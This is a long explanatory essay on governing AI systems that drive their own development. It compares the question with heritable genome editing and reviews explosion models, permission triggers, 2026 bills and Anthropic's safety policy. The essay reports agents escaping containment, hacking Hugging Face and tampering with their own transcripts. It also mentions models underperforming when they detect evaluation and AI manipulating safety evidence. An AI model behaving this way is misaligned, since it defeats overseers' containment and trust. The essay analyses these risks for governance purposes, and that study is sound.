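# Who should be able to authorize AI systems to drive their own development

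## What is being authorized, and why gene editing is the comparison

AI-driven AI development means research in which AI systems choose, run and judge the work that produces their successors, with little or no human supervision. Nobody has yet handed over all of this work, but frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable models) already delegate much of it to their own systems and aim to delegate more. The question is who, if anyone, has the standing to authorize the rest, and on what terms.

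Biologists have faced a similar question about heritable genome editing since 2015. This kind of editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm used to start a pregnancy, so that the resulting person's descendants can inherit the change. Scientists, governments and international bodies have argued for more than a decade over who could permit it, leaving a long record against which to check proposals for AI.

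### The loop

Developing a frontier model takes many experiments. Engineers write the code that prepares data and keeps thousands of chips working together. Researchers test changes to the method at small scale, keep the ones that help, then commit to a large training run that can take three months or more.

An AI system can take over AI development in stages. It begins by writing code to a person's specification. Then it runs experiments, reads the results, fixes what broke and tries again. Choosing which experiments are worth the computing time is a harder skill. If the system can do that too, and can train a new model, test it and put it to the same work, the process becomes a loop. The new model does each of these jobs better than the old one did, so its own successor is ready sooner or is more capable. This loop is called recursive self-improvement.

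Writers use the term "recursive self-improvement" loosely. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) applies it even where humans do almost all of the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Favaro and Clark, June 2026) reserves it for a system that can autonomously design and develop its own successor. The difference matters when drafting rules, because a ban on recursive self-improvement in Ord's sense would outlaw ordinary work at frontier AI developers.

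AI can be involved in AI development to different degrees. With AI assistance, people do the research and the model supplies pieces of it, such as a snippet of code. With substantial automation under human direction, AI systems write and run most of the code while people set the goals and judge the results. In full recursive self-improvement, AI systems carry out the whole development cycle with no human directing it.

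Anthropic has moved well past using AI only for assistance. As of May 2026, its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged. In one study that spring, Claude-powered agents investigated whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment, but humans had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

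No developer has reached full recursive self-improvement. Favaro and Clark say the remaining gap is judgment, which includes picking problems worth the effort, telling sound results from misleading ones and deciding when to abandon a line of work. They suspect that models may eventually acquire this skill, as they have acquired others they once lacked, but they concede it is unclear whether present training methods can produce it.

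AI could substantially speed up its own development before fully automating it. METR (2026), a research organization that measures what AI models can do, objected to an Anthropic risk report partly because the company's argument overlooked this possibility. According to *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), METR later estimated that Anthropic's models had improved in one year by about as much as they previously would have in two, and that AI help with coding accounted for 80% of the speed-up. METR considered the estimate substantially uncertain, and outsiders cannot check it because Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most useful.

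### From loop to explosion

The idea that such a loop could run away is sixty years old. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good favored building such a machine early because he thought human survival depended on it. He added the proviso that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

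This argument is incomplete. It gives a reason to think that a machine could design a better one, but it doesn't show how much better the new machine would be or how long designing it would take. If each improvement takes far more effort than the one before, the process continues but makes little progress.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) try to fill that gap. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that packs years of advances into months or less. It focuses on software because a developer can use an improved model for further research almost immediately, whereas better chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

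The size of the potential AI workforce explains much of their concern. They estimate that OpenAI alone has the computing power to generate around ten trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day, and that a model uses roughly 500,000 tokens to do a human researcher's daily work. That makes OpenAI's daily capacity equivalent to about 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error in either direction, the low end is still 2 million, compared with the thousands of people frontier developers now employ. They assume that expert-level systems will need about as much computing power to run as today's.

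Four frictions could stop such a workforce from achieving much:

- diminishing returns, as the easy discoveries run out and extra researchers duplicate each other's efforts;
- shortages of computing power for experiments and of data for training;
- tasks that resist automation and hold up everything else;
- processes that simply take time, above all long training runs.

Chan and colleagues measure diminishing returns with a single number, r, the returns to research effort. Roughly, r is how many times software quality doubles for each doubling of research effort. Suppose AI systems do all the research, so that doubling software quality effectively doubles the workforce. If r is below 1, doubling the workforce less than doubles quality, so each round of research adds proportionally less to the workforce than the last, and progress slows. If r is exactly 1, the pace holds steady. If r is above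 1, doubling the workforce more than doubles quality, and progress accelerates until r falls to 1 or below, which it eventually must because computation has physical limits.

The model underneath comes from the economics of innovation. Write A for software quality and E for effective research labour. Then, leaving out constants,

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where λ measures how much extra labour speeds up progress and β how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Full automation makes E proportional to A, so the growth rate of A varies as A^(λ−β). That rate climbs whenever λ exceeds β, and r is λ divided by β.

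Ho and Whitfill used historical data on three subfields of AI research to produce central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues average the underlying figures to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling after full automation takes 4.5 months, the first nine take about 17 months. By then, progress that now takes a year would take about five weeks.

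That result is less certain than it looks. The 90% intervals around the three estimates run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21, so two of the three are consistent with progress that fades. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the distinct authors who had published in a field, which is a rough proxy. Computing power also grew fast throughout the period, so the estimates may credit researchers with gains that came from the extra computing power.

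The λ of 1.40 may itself be a symptom of this. Taken literally, it means doubling researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. The standard theory, as Ord sets it out, puts λ at or below 1 because people get in each other's way. Other errors point in the opposite direction. Most estimates of r ignore improvements that developers make after initial training, and a few brilliant systems might be worth more than any number of mediocre ones.

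There is less evidence about the remaining frictions. The limited data available imply that software alone cannot produce an explosion if experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs, but it is not settled whether they must. Data is a smaller obstacle in mathematics and coding, where a model can generate attempts and check them quickly, than in biology, where feedback from the physical world is slow. Training runs may also limit how fast development can go.

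Ord defines generation time as the time one trip round the loop takes. He proves that capability cannot grow without limit by a fixed date unless generation time shrinks towards zero, however large the gain on each trip. He thinks it far more likely that generation time hits a minimum. Growth would then speed up, settle into a faster but steady exponential, and eventually flatten. A year's progress could still happen in five weeks, because a tenfold pace does not require unlimited growth.

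So the route to an explosion is coherent, and the central estimates favour it, but they assume full automation, which no developer has achieved. Chan and colleagues judge that productivity gains had not reached the necessary threshold by September 2026, but that newer systems were probably approaching it.

If AI systems drove their own development, people would mainly benefit by getting medical cures, new materials and new manufacturing methods sooner, perhaps by years or decades. Slower progress would deliver these anyway, but the wait matters a great deal to someone with a fatal disease, so delay would do harm.

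One danger is speed, since AI can hasten the design of both a virus and a vaccine, but people still have to manufacture and administer the vaccine. People might also lose control of systems they no longer understand, and one company or government might gain enough of a lead to ignore every check on its power. Chan and colleagues also give reasons for doubt. Systems may become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before they are superhuman in general, laboratory work and supply chains would still take time, and the same automation could speed up safety research.

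### Irreversible and global

The case for requiring special permission, beyond what an ordinary powerful technology needs, rests on the claims that nobody can reverse the step and that it affects everyone.

Irreversibility is a better argument about people than about machines. As humans do less of the research, they lose both the chances to catch faults and the expertise to recognize them. The argument is weak for the machines themselves, because a developer can stop a training run, delete a model or return to last year's version. But a system with bad aims could corrupt the training of its successors, and Ord notes that one such system might spoil every later one this way. Systems that escaped their operators' computers might also persist where nobody could switch them off.

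Part of this has already happened on a small scale. Chan and colleagues recount that during security tests in 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. Outside investigators later examined the episode in detail. It is good evidence that containment can fail, but it does little to show that such a failure must be permanent.

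The loop might also stall, leaving little to reverse. "Irreversible" is therefore best read as a claim about risk. Recovery may become impossible past some point, and nobody knows how to locate that point beforehand.

"Global" is similarly ambiguous. The development takes place in the data centres of a few companies, each of which answers to a national government, but its results cross borders. A state with a modest lead in military research could turn it into a decisive one, and rivals that foresaw this might threaten or attack first. People in countries without a frontier developer would live with the outcome despite having had no part in the choice.

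The effects would not reach everywhere at once, though. Anthropic points out that more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use or make an election happen sooner, and that such delays would set the pace of change for most people. If rival developers catch up quickly, the balance of power may also hold better than it does in the worst scenarios. And even if the effects are worldwide, it does not follow that a worldwide body should make the decision.

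### Heritable genome editing

CRISPR-Cas9 is a molecular tool for altering DNA. A short guide molecule leads a cutting enzyme to a chosen place in the genome, and when the cell repairs the cut, researchers can disable or rewrite a gene there. Earlier methods existed, but CRISPR is precise and easy to use. *Trust in Science* (Guttinger, 2017) recounts how this ease of use prompted scientists to call for a partial ban in 2015.

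The ban was partial because the same tool has two very different uses. Somatic editing alters a patient's body cells, such as blood or liver cells, and the change dies with that patient. An edit to an egg, a sperm or an early embryo can reach every cell of the resulting child. *Limits of Responsibility* (Hurlbut, 2015) explains that this includes the cells from which the child's own children will come. Through a single birth, a clinic's mistake may therefore pass to later generations. A patient offered somatic treatment can weigh the risks and refuse, but the child and grandchildren cannot refuse an edit made before they existed.

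In *A Prudent Path Forward* (2015), Baltimore, Berg and colleagues proposed a discussion among researchers, industry, regulators and the public, and asked scientists to strongly discourage any clinical use of heritable editing in the meantime. Henry Greely, a Stanford law professor and one of the 18 signatories, wrote in *Of Science, CRISPR-Cas9, and Asilomar* (2015) that he read the request as covering making babies but not laboratory research on cells.

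In both gene editing and AI, a few experts can take a step whose consequences pass from one generation to the next and affect people who never agreed to it. In both fields, some of those experts were also among the first to ask for restraint. *CRISPR Democracy*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, raises a question about the 2015 appeal that also applies to AI, which is what role scientists should have in governing the future of a democratic society.

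The two words fit gene editing less well than people often suppose. Nobody can remove an edit from a living person, but a parent who carries it on one of two gene copies passes it to only about half of their children, and a later generation could select embryos without it. On "global", Greely accepted that Germany or South Dakota might prohibit the practice while Singapore or California encouraged it, provided that each had debated it openly. He worried more about edits to wild species, in which a "gene drive" can spread a chosen variant through an entire population. AI-driven AI development looks more like a gene drive than an edited baby in this respect, because its effects could reach countries that had forbidden it.

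Demand also differs, in a way that should worry anyone hoping to copy the biologists. Restraint in genetics has so far faced little financial pressure. Greely could think of very few couples who would need heritable editing to have a healthy child, such as those in which both partners have cystic fibrosis; nearly everyone else at risk could test and select embryos instead. Frontier developers, however, each stand to gain a large competitive advantage from automating their research.

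The events to which the comparison will return are these:

- 2015: Baltimore, Berg and colleagues appeal for restraint; an international summit makes safety and "broad societal consensus" conditions of clinical use.
- 2018: He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist, announces the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited.
- 2019: Scientists from several countries call for a global moratorium; a Chinese court sentences He to prison.
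- 2020–2021: An international commission describes a cautious route to first uses; the World Health Organization publishes a governance framework.
- 2023: A third international summit, in London, declares heritable editing still unacceptable.
- 2026: Anthropic reports on its progress towards recursive self-improvement in June; Chan and colleagues urge governments to prepare for an intelligence explosion in September.

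## Defining the act that needs permission

Rules on heritable genome editing can attach to a single physical act, the transfer of an edited embryo to a uterus. Until a doctor transfers the embryo, it cannot become a child, and a scientist can still destroy it. The organizers of the 2015 summit drew the line at transfer, saying that laboratory editing of embryos should continue but nobody should use the edited embryos to start a pregnancy. British law likewise forbids placing an embryo with altered DNA in a woman. The country's fertility regulator could therefore license Kathy Niakan, a biologist in London, to edit embryos for research in 2016, provided she transferred none. Other laboratories had edited human embryos before He Jiankui did, but he crossed that line by transferring his.

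The line is clear in most cases, but not all. Since 2015 Britain has allowed some clinics to replace faulty mitochondria, the cell's energy-producing structures, with a donor's, and daughters can pass that change on. A technique that edited the sperm-forming cells in a man's body could produce heritable changes without an embryo transfer. Apart from such cases, a transfer involves a clinic, a patient and a date, so an investigator can establish whether it happened.

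AI development has no equivalent moment. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 17 described a gradual shift from AI that speeds up people's research to AI that runs whole research cycles alone. Public release has a date but comes too late to serve as the line, because developers use new models for research before releasing them.

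The interviewees disagreed about whether regulators should set "red lines" at all. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes one who warned that the more concrete a line becomes, the less it has to do with the danger it is meant to address. That warning applies to all four of the obvious triggers for requiring permission: a capability test, the share of research done without human direction, the measured rate of progress, and the computing power given to automated research.

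### Four possible triggers

A legislature could require permission for any model that passes a test of AI research skill. Existing tests include PaperBench, which tests whether a model can replicate published machine-learning papers. This approach is attractive because a developer can run the test before putting the model to work.

Benchmark scores are hard to interpret, though. Benchmarks mostly leave out the vague goals, long projects and heavy coordination of real research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) concludes that a rising score can show that automation is getting closer without showing how far away it is. Test questions also leak into training data, which inflates results. Scores that are too low are more worrying for a regulator. Results depend heavily on the software tools around the model, so a developer that wanted a low score could test with poor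 tools. Models also increasingly recognize when they are being evaluated and adjust their behavior, so a model might underperform without its developer intending it.

Measuring how much research AI systems do without human direction comes closer to the act that needs permission. Anthropic grades its work this way, on a scale from the research organization Epoch AI. Bodkin and colleagues report that AI "leads" when it completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. In August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development, and more than 90% was at the "collaborates" level or above.

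That definition does not require the person to understand what they approve. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher who barely looks at raw code any more. A developer could therefore keep its share of undirected work as low as it liked by having staff sign off on work they had not read. It could also split one long autonomous project into twenty short ones, each beginning with a human request. Staff surveys would not settle how much work is undirected. METR found that the survey in Anthropic's February risk report gave little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

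Bodkin and colleagues propose a check against people approving research they don't understand. Independent auditors would pick a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help, much as in a thesis defense. Those people would need to thoroughly understand its design, behavior and process, but would not have to explain why the resulting model behaves as it does, since hardly anyone can. If they failed, work on that piece would stop until they fixed the problem. This would let outsiders test for "human direction", although the auditors would see only a sample of the research and would have to use their judgment to assess how well people understood it.

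Anthropic has adopted a trigger based on the rate of progress. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the July 2026 version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary safety rules, sets two conditions. Capabilities must be advancing, or the company must expect them to advance, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI automation must plausibly be the cause. The trigger depends on the speed of progress, which is what makes the loop dangerous, rather than on how a developer organizes its staff.

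It is difficult to measure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the source of the estimate that progress had roughly doubled. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and drops to 1.4 with other companies' models included. Cotra concludes that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold, while Anthropic wrote in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" it. The published numbers are compatible with both positions, and the redactions keep outsiders from determining which is right.

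Finding the cause of a speedup is even harder. Epoch AI found that progress on three of four capability measures had sped up relative to their trend since 2023, seemingly because of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Progress among those models was two to three times as fast as among the others. A rule based on speed alone would have treated this new technique as automation. A regulator who used the reasoning-model years as the baseline could make the opposite error and miss a real effect of automation. A developer could also lower its measured rate by keeping its best models out of the comparison. Finally, no one can confirm a doubling until after the work that caused it has happened.

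Computing power looks more promising, because chips are physical and a regulator can set a limit before the work begins. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal by Lifland and colleagues to cap the computing power used for capabilities research and to impose a delay before a new model may work on AI research. The weak point is classifying how the computing power is used, because the same chips can run an agent that improves a product, tests a safeguard or designs the next model, and some jobs do more than one of these. Chan, Padarath and colleagues say that a system for classifying such use still needs to be built.

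A cap would also have to be surprisingly small. Chan and colleagues, in their paper on the intelligence explosion, estimate that one frontier developer's computing power could sustain the equivalent of millions of top researchers or more, given expert-level systems. One percent of that computing power would sustain at least 10,000, and frontier developers now employ only thousands. A cap on the share of computing power would allow more research as the company bought more chips, and any fixed cap would allow more as models needed less computing power to run.

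### The same work under different thresholds

Suppose an engineer asks an AI agent to speed up part of the code that will train the next model. The agent writes a change and tests it. The engineer sends it back once with a correction, then approves it.

By Anthropic's count of merged code, Claude wrote this change, so it belongs in the "over 80%" that the company reported for May 2026. On Epoch AI's scale, it is probably work that AI "leads", which rose from 1% to 26% between March and August. Google DeepMind instead measures how many code changes need a human to steer or contribute. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reported that about 88% of the company's changes still did. This change would be counted among them because the engineer steered it.

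Thresholds make the disagreement concrete. None of those below is law, except that the last follows Anthropic's own policy in simplified form.

| A developer needs permission once... | Reported figure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes more than half of its merged code | Anthropic: over 80% | Barred without permission |
| AI leads more than half of its research work | Anthropic: 26% | Permitted |
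| AI leads more than a quarter of its research work | Anthropic: 26% | Barred without permission |
| More than a quarter of its code changes need no human | Google DeepMind: about 12% | Permitted |
| More than a tenth of its code changes need no human | Google DeepMind: about 12% | Barred without permission |
| AI doubles its rate of progress | Anthropic: about 2 times, or 1.4 with other companies' models | Barred or permitted, depending on the method |

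Anthropic would therefore need permission under a rule that set a 50% threshold for code written by AI, but not under one that set the same threshold for research led by AI. Whether a capability test would require permission also depends on its pass mark. Chan and colleagues note that the best systems complete some research tasks that take experts hours to days, yet OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some of the company's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish. Today's models would meet a threshold based on completing some expert research tasks, but GPT-6 would not meet one that required matching people at everything. None of these figures measures computing power, so we can't tell from them whether either company would exceed a compute cap.

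The figures in the table can't establish whether Anthropic has automated more than Google DeepMind, though perhaps it has. Anthropic's figures cover merged code and research work, while Google DeepMind's cover only code changes. The companies also treat human corrections differently. Anthropic can still count AI as "leading" when an engineer corrects its work, whereas Google DeepMind attributes a change to humans if an engineer corrected it. OpenAI's statement that AI assists "practically all parts of the company" includes no number to compare with either.

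The amount of code written is a poor measure of research. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, notes that research did not necessarily grow eightfold, because coding is only part of the job. Assuming each line is as good as before, he estimates from economic models that coding agents more than double a researcher's total output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. A company could also raise the share of its code written by AI by accepting longer code from the AI.

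### Better indicators

Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 indicators because they think each has faults that others can make up for. Several directly address empty approvals. A developer could compare how many past AI-generated pieces of code and analyses had defects under different levels of human review. It could also instruct an AI system to sabotage experiments in a controlled setting and record how often the developer's safeguards detected the sabotage, although that would not show whether the system would try such a thing unprompted. Time-tracking software could show whether researchers still spend hours checking work.

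Financial indicators are cruder but probably harder to fake. If computing power takes a growing share of research spending, AI may be replacing staff. Higher chip prices could also push that share up, so a regulator would want to check headcount too.

The most useful indicator for someone drafting a permission is what Chan and colleagues call an AI permission list. It records which actions a company's AI systems may take and how much human approval, if any, each one needs. An entry might cover starting a large training run or changing a successor's training data. The 26% figure describes a condition that builds up over months, whereas adding an action to the list of those an AI system may do unsupervised is a decision with a date and a person who made it, as an embryo transfer is. However, a company might keep an action off the unsupervised list while its staff approve every request automatically.

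### The wording of the 2026 bills

A workable definition should exclude the engineer described above but cover a developer whose agents design, train and test a successor while staff approve a summary they do not understand. Most of the American proposals of 2026 get one of these two cases wrong.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, is the broadest. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) notes that the bill mentions recursive self-improvement once and never defines it. Instead, the bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of six "precursor" traits. One trait is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. The sponsors said in September that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI". On that reading,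 the engineer's agent would be illegal, and so would the same model used only to draft letters. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes another trait, the ability of a system to modify its own functions, which could cover ordinary software.

*Reason*, a libertarian magazine, opposes the bill, but its objection rests on the text. The sponsors could reply that they want breadth, since the bill would also pause advanced AI development. That answer is coherent for a pause, but it doesn't help define which research needs special permission. The wording may also have a gap, because it applies to "a system". A developer could divide the research among several specialized models and argue that none of them could automate it alone.

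Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act is narrower. According to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026), which draws on a CNBC report, the bill would bar models that recursively self-improve until safeguards exist and an agency approves. The same would apply to any model that, on its own, rewrites its central goals or the controls that contain it or shut it down. Changing a shutdown control is a fairly definite act, and the engineer's agent doesn't do it. "Recursively self-improve" still needs a definition, because the literal meaning might miss the main case, in which a model builds a different model without changing itself, while Ord's loose sense would cover the engineer.

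Governor Gavin Newsom's November recommendations for California err in the opposite direction. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) describes the recursive self-improvement they address as a scenario in which a model can design its successor "without human input". Almost any human involvement would count as input, even telling the agents to begin. If that phrase became the legal test, the developer whose staff don't understand the work would fall outside it. So would all the work that Claude "leads" at Anthropic, because each task starts with a human request.

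A 2024 international statement by AI scientists went slightly further, calling for "explicit human approval and assistance" before any system replicated or improved itself, as quoted by Bodkin and colleagues. "Assistance" requires a person to take part, though the statement does not specify how much. The proposed Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have federal evaluators measure automation but would not bar it. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the act refers to work completed "without human review". Such work is easier to count than work completed without human input, but a brief glance could count as review.

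Representative Brad Sherman's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* would extend a definition in a House bill to any AI process that "may possess" certain properties, and it gives "recursively self-improving AI" as one example. "May" sets a very low bar, because a developer would have trouble showing that a capable system could not have such a property.

California's Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which Senator Josh Becker and Attorney General Rob Bonta introduced on 7 December, mostly avoids defining a forbidden act. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill would limit the share of computing power the largest developers may devote to AI systems that build more capable successors, and would make those developers wait before using a new model internally to train others. Because the bill limits this activity without distinguishing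 supervised from unsupervised work, the engineer could keep working, and so could the developer whose staff don't understand the work, as long as it stayed within its allowance. The bill would apply only to the five fastest-moving developers, so a sixth could do the same research without a limit.

Of these proposals, the waiting period comes closest to a sharp line, because a developer could log the first internal use of a new model to train another. A drafter could combine it with the permission list. The rule might forbid a frontier developer to let an AI system start a training run above a set size, or change a successor's objectives or safeguards, unless a named person has approved that action and can explain it to an auditor. The rule would not cover the engineer's code change, but staff who approve actions they don't understand would fail the audit. A developer might still avoid the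 size limit by improving an existing model through many small rounds of training, which Chan and colleagues describe as a possible way around long training runs, so the limit would have to count those rounds together.

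## Who gives permission today

Frontier developers decide for themselves how much research to hand to a new model. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws relevant to this decision, but none requires developers to get outside approval first.

Developers usually make this decision gradually. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes a process, "Handoff", in which a company delegates AI research to its internal agents until people no longer direct, carry out, review or authorize any of it. The volume of work already makes it impractical for people to approve each task. OpenAI recently reported that its research organization used 5.7 agent workdays per human researcher per day.

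### One model's path through Anthropic

Anthropic has published enough about its rules for an outsider to follow a decision through most of its stages. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December.

Anthropic built a model for internal use only, which its August 2026 *Risk Report* calls Model 2. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, while the company's Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. A research team would want to give more work to a model like this.

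Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy does not specify who may propose letting AI systems drive their own development. The company's experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then make the final decision on the risk assessment and any plans that depend on it. Afterwards they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The board and the Trust must approve the report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic adds little to the danger its competitors already create.

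Claude also takes part by reviewing Anthropic's misalignment assessment. The August report includes this review, and Mowshowitz notes that Claude raised a concern he shared. Claude's review may well catch mistakes, but Claude belongs to the family of models under assessment. Anthropic warns that once AI can automate research, AI systems might produce much of the evidence about their own safety and might manipulate it.

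Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering models already in use, and a model can start work before a report covers it. If Anthropic concludes that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed publicly, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The August report describes a review before internal deployment, and the Responsible Scaling Officer approves "relevant" deployment decisions, but the policy sets out no steps for that review.

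It is even less clear who must approve a wider role for a model already in use. Suppose Model 2 could at first only propose training runs, and a team later let it start them. Anthropic must report on any internal model it deploys for "large-scale, fully autonomous research", which is close to what this permission would cover. But the rule requires only a report, and only once a model's role has expanded that far. Whether each smaller step needs approval depends on how the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy.

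Anthropic's employees can object. The company shows the unredacted report to at least 200 of them, accepts anonymous complaints, promises to protect those who complain, and tells the board about complaints every quarter. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. But the complaints process deals with breaches of the policy. An employee who thinks a decision is reckless even though it follows the policy can say so, but has no formal way to get it overturned.

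Warnings don't help much if executives can dismiss them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

The Trust has more power than the staff. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, the Trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors. It can also demand an outside review of a Risk Report, though it did not do so in August. Once the shares are on sale, the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust, which would give them the final say.

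### What happens at the threshold

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for AI research ability that a company can reach in two ways. Its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than five times the cost, or AI could double the company's rate of progress, as described above.

Anthropic, which had earlier said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, told investors in a filing of 10 November that it had met it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company as basing this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages. Acting on a forecast avoids the delay in confirming a doubling, but the company did not say which future models it had in mind or how much faster it expected them to make progress.

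Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop or to ask anyone's permission. The company plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for suspicious behavior by people or models. It also plans to pursue ambitious security projects, test Claude's tendencies systematically and regularly publish what it finds. It recommends much more for the industry as a whole. For example, it says a developer should make a strong case that not even its chief executive could use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic aspires to meet these recommendations but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

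Anthropic does promise to delay in two situations. The first is when it has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then wait until it could make a strong argument that it had contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. The second is when every competitor with such a model can show strong safety measures and Anthropic has not yet matched them. Neither promise applies in a close race among developers with uneven safeguards.

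The November determination may not trigger a mandatory outside review. Anthropic must get one when a report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions. It defines "highly capable" by the same research threshold. A day before the filing, it judged that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, had not met that threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. If the determination rests on models that do not exist yet, Anthropic could argue that no current model needs the review.

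Outside reviewers have no veto. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models in use on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then, though most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards "not crossed". Zinner reports that the public version of Anthropic's report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, while METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the private version. METR published its review on 5 November, nearly four months after 15 July, and Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from it.

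### A weaker promise than before

Anthropic's rules used to work more like a permission. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, recounts that the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. A 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company deploy, or even store, a model past a capability threshold only once the required safeguards were working.

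Anthropic dropped that unconditional commitment in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. Two weeks earlier, it had written that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed the lower of its two thresholds for AI research, which concerned automating the work of an entry-level researcher. Version 3.4 no longer includes that threshold. The timing is awkward, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic dropped the commitment because of this difficulty.

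The company gives competition as its reason. It argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. This is a serious argument against asking one company to stop alone. But any of the leading developers could make the same argument, and if all of them accept it, none of them will stop.

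Some later changes tightened the rules. In April the Trust gained the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In July, however, Anthropic stopped showing unredacted reports to all regular-clearance staff. It also clarified that AI would not cross the acceleration threshold by merely keeping progress steady while other sources of progress dried up, no matter how much slower progress would have been without AI. That fits the aim of detecting a runaway loop, but it means AI could be doing most of the research without crossing the threshold.

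The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the risk assessments and also propose changes to the policy, but the board must approve those changes after consulting the Trust. Mowshowitz still expects Anthropic or any other leading developer to adjust a threshold that it has technically crossed if crossing it seems harmless. He also expects them to be careful with an obviously risky model that falls short of the threshold. He credits both companies with mostly sensible release decisions, but objects that a commitment is only useful if the company honors it when it would rather not. Anthropic can still pause voluntarily, and in November it delayed a training run.

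OpenAI and Google DeepMind set similar thresholds in the 2025 versions of their frameworks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 called for halting development of any model capable of recursive self-improvement until the company had specified adequate safeguards. An internal advisory group made recommendations, executives decided, and a board committee could reverse their decision. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protections. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 extended the company's safety reviews to some large-scale internal deployments. Both frameworks predate the 2026 figures on automation, so they are better evidence of how each company framed the decision than of the rules that bind it now.

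### What the law adds

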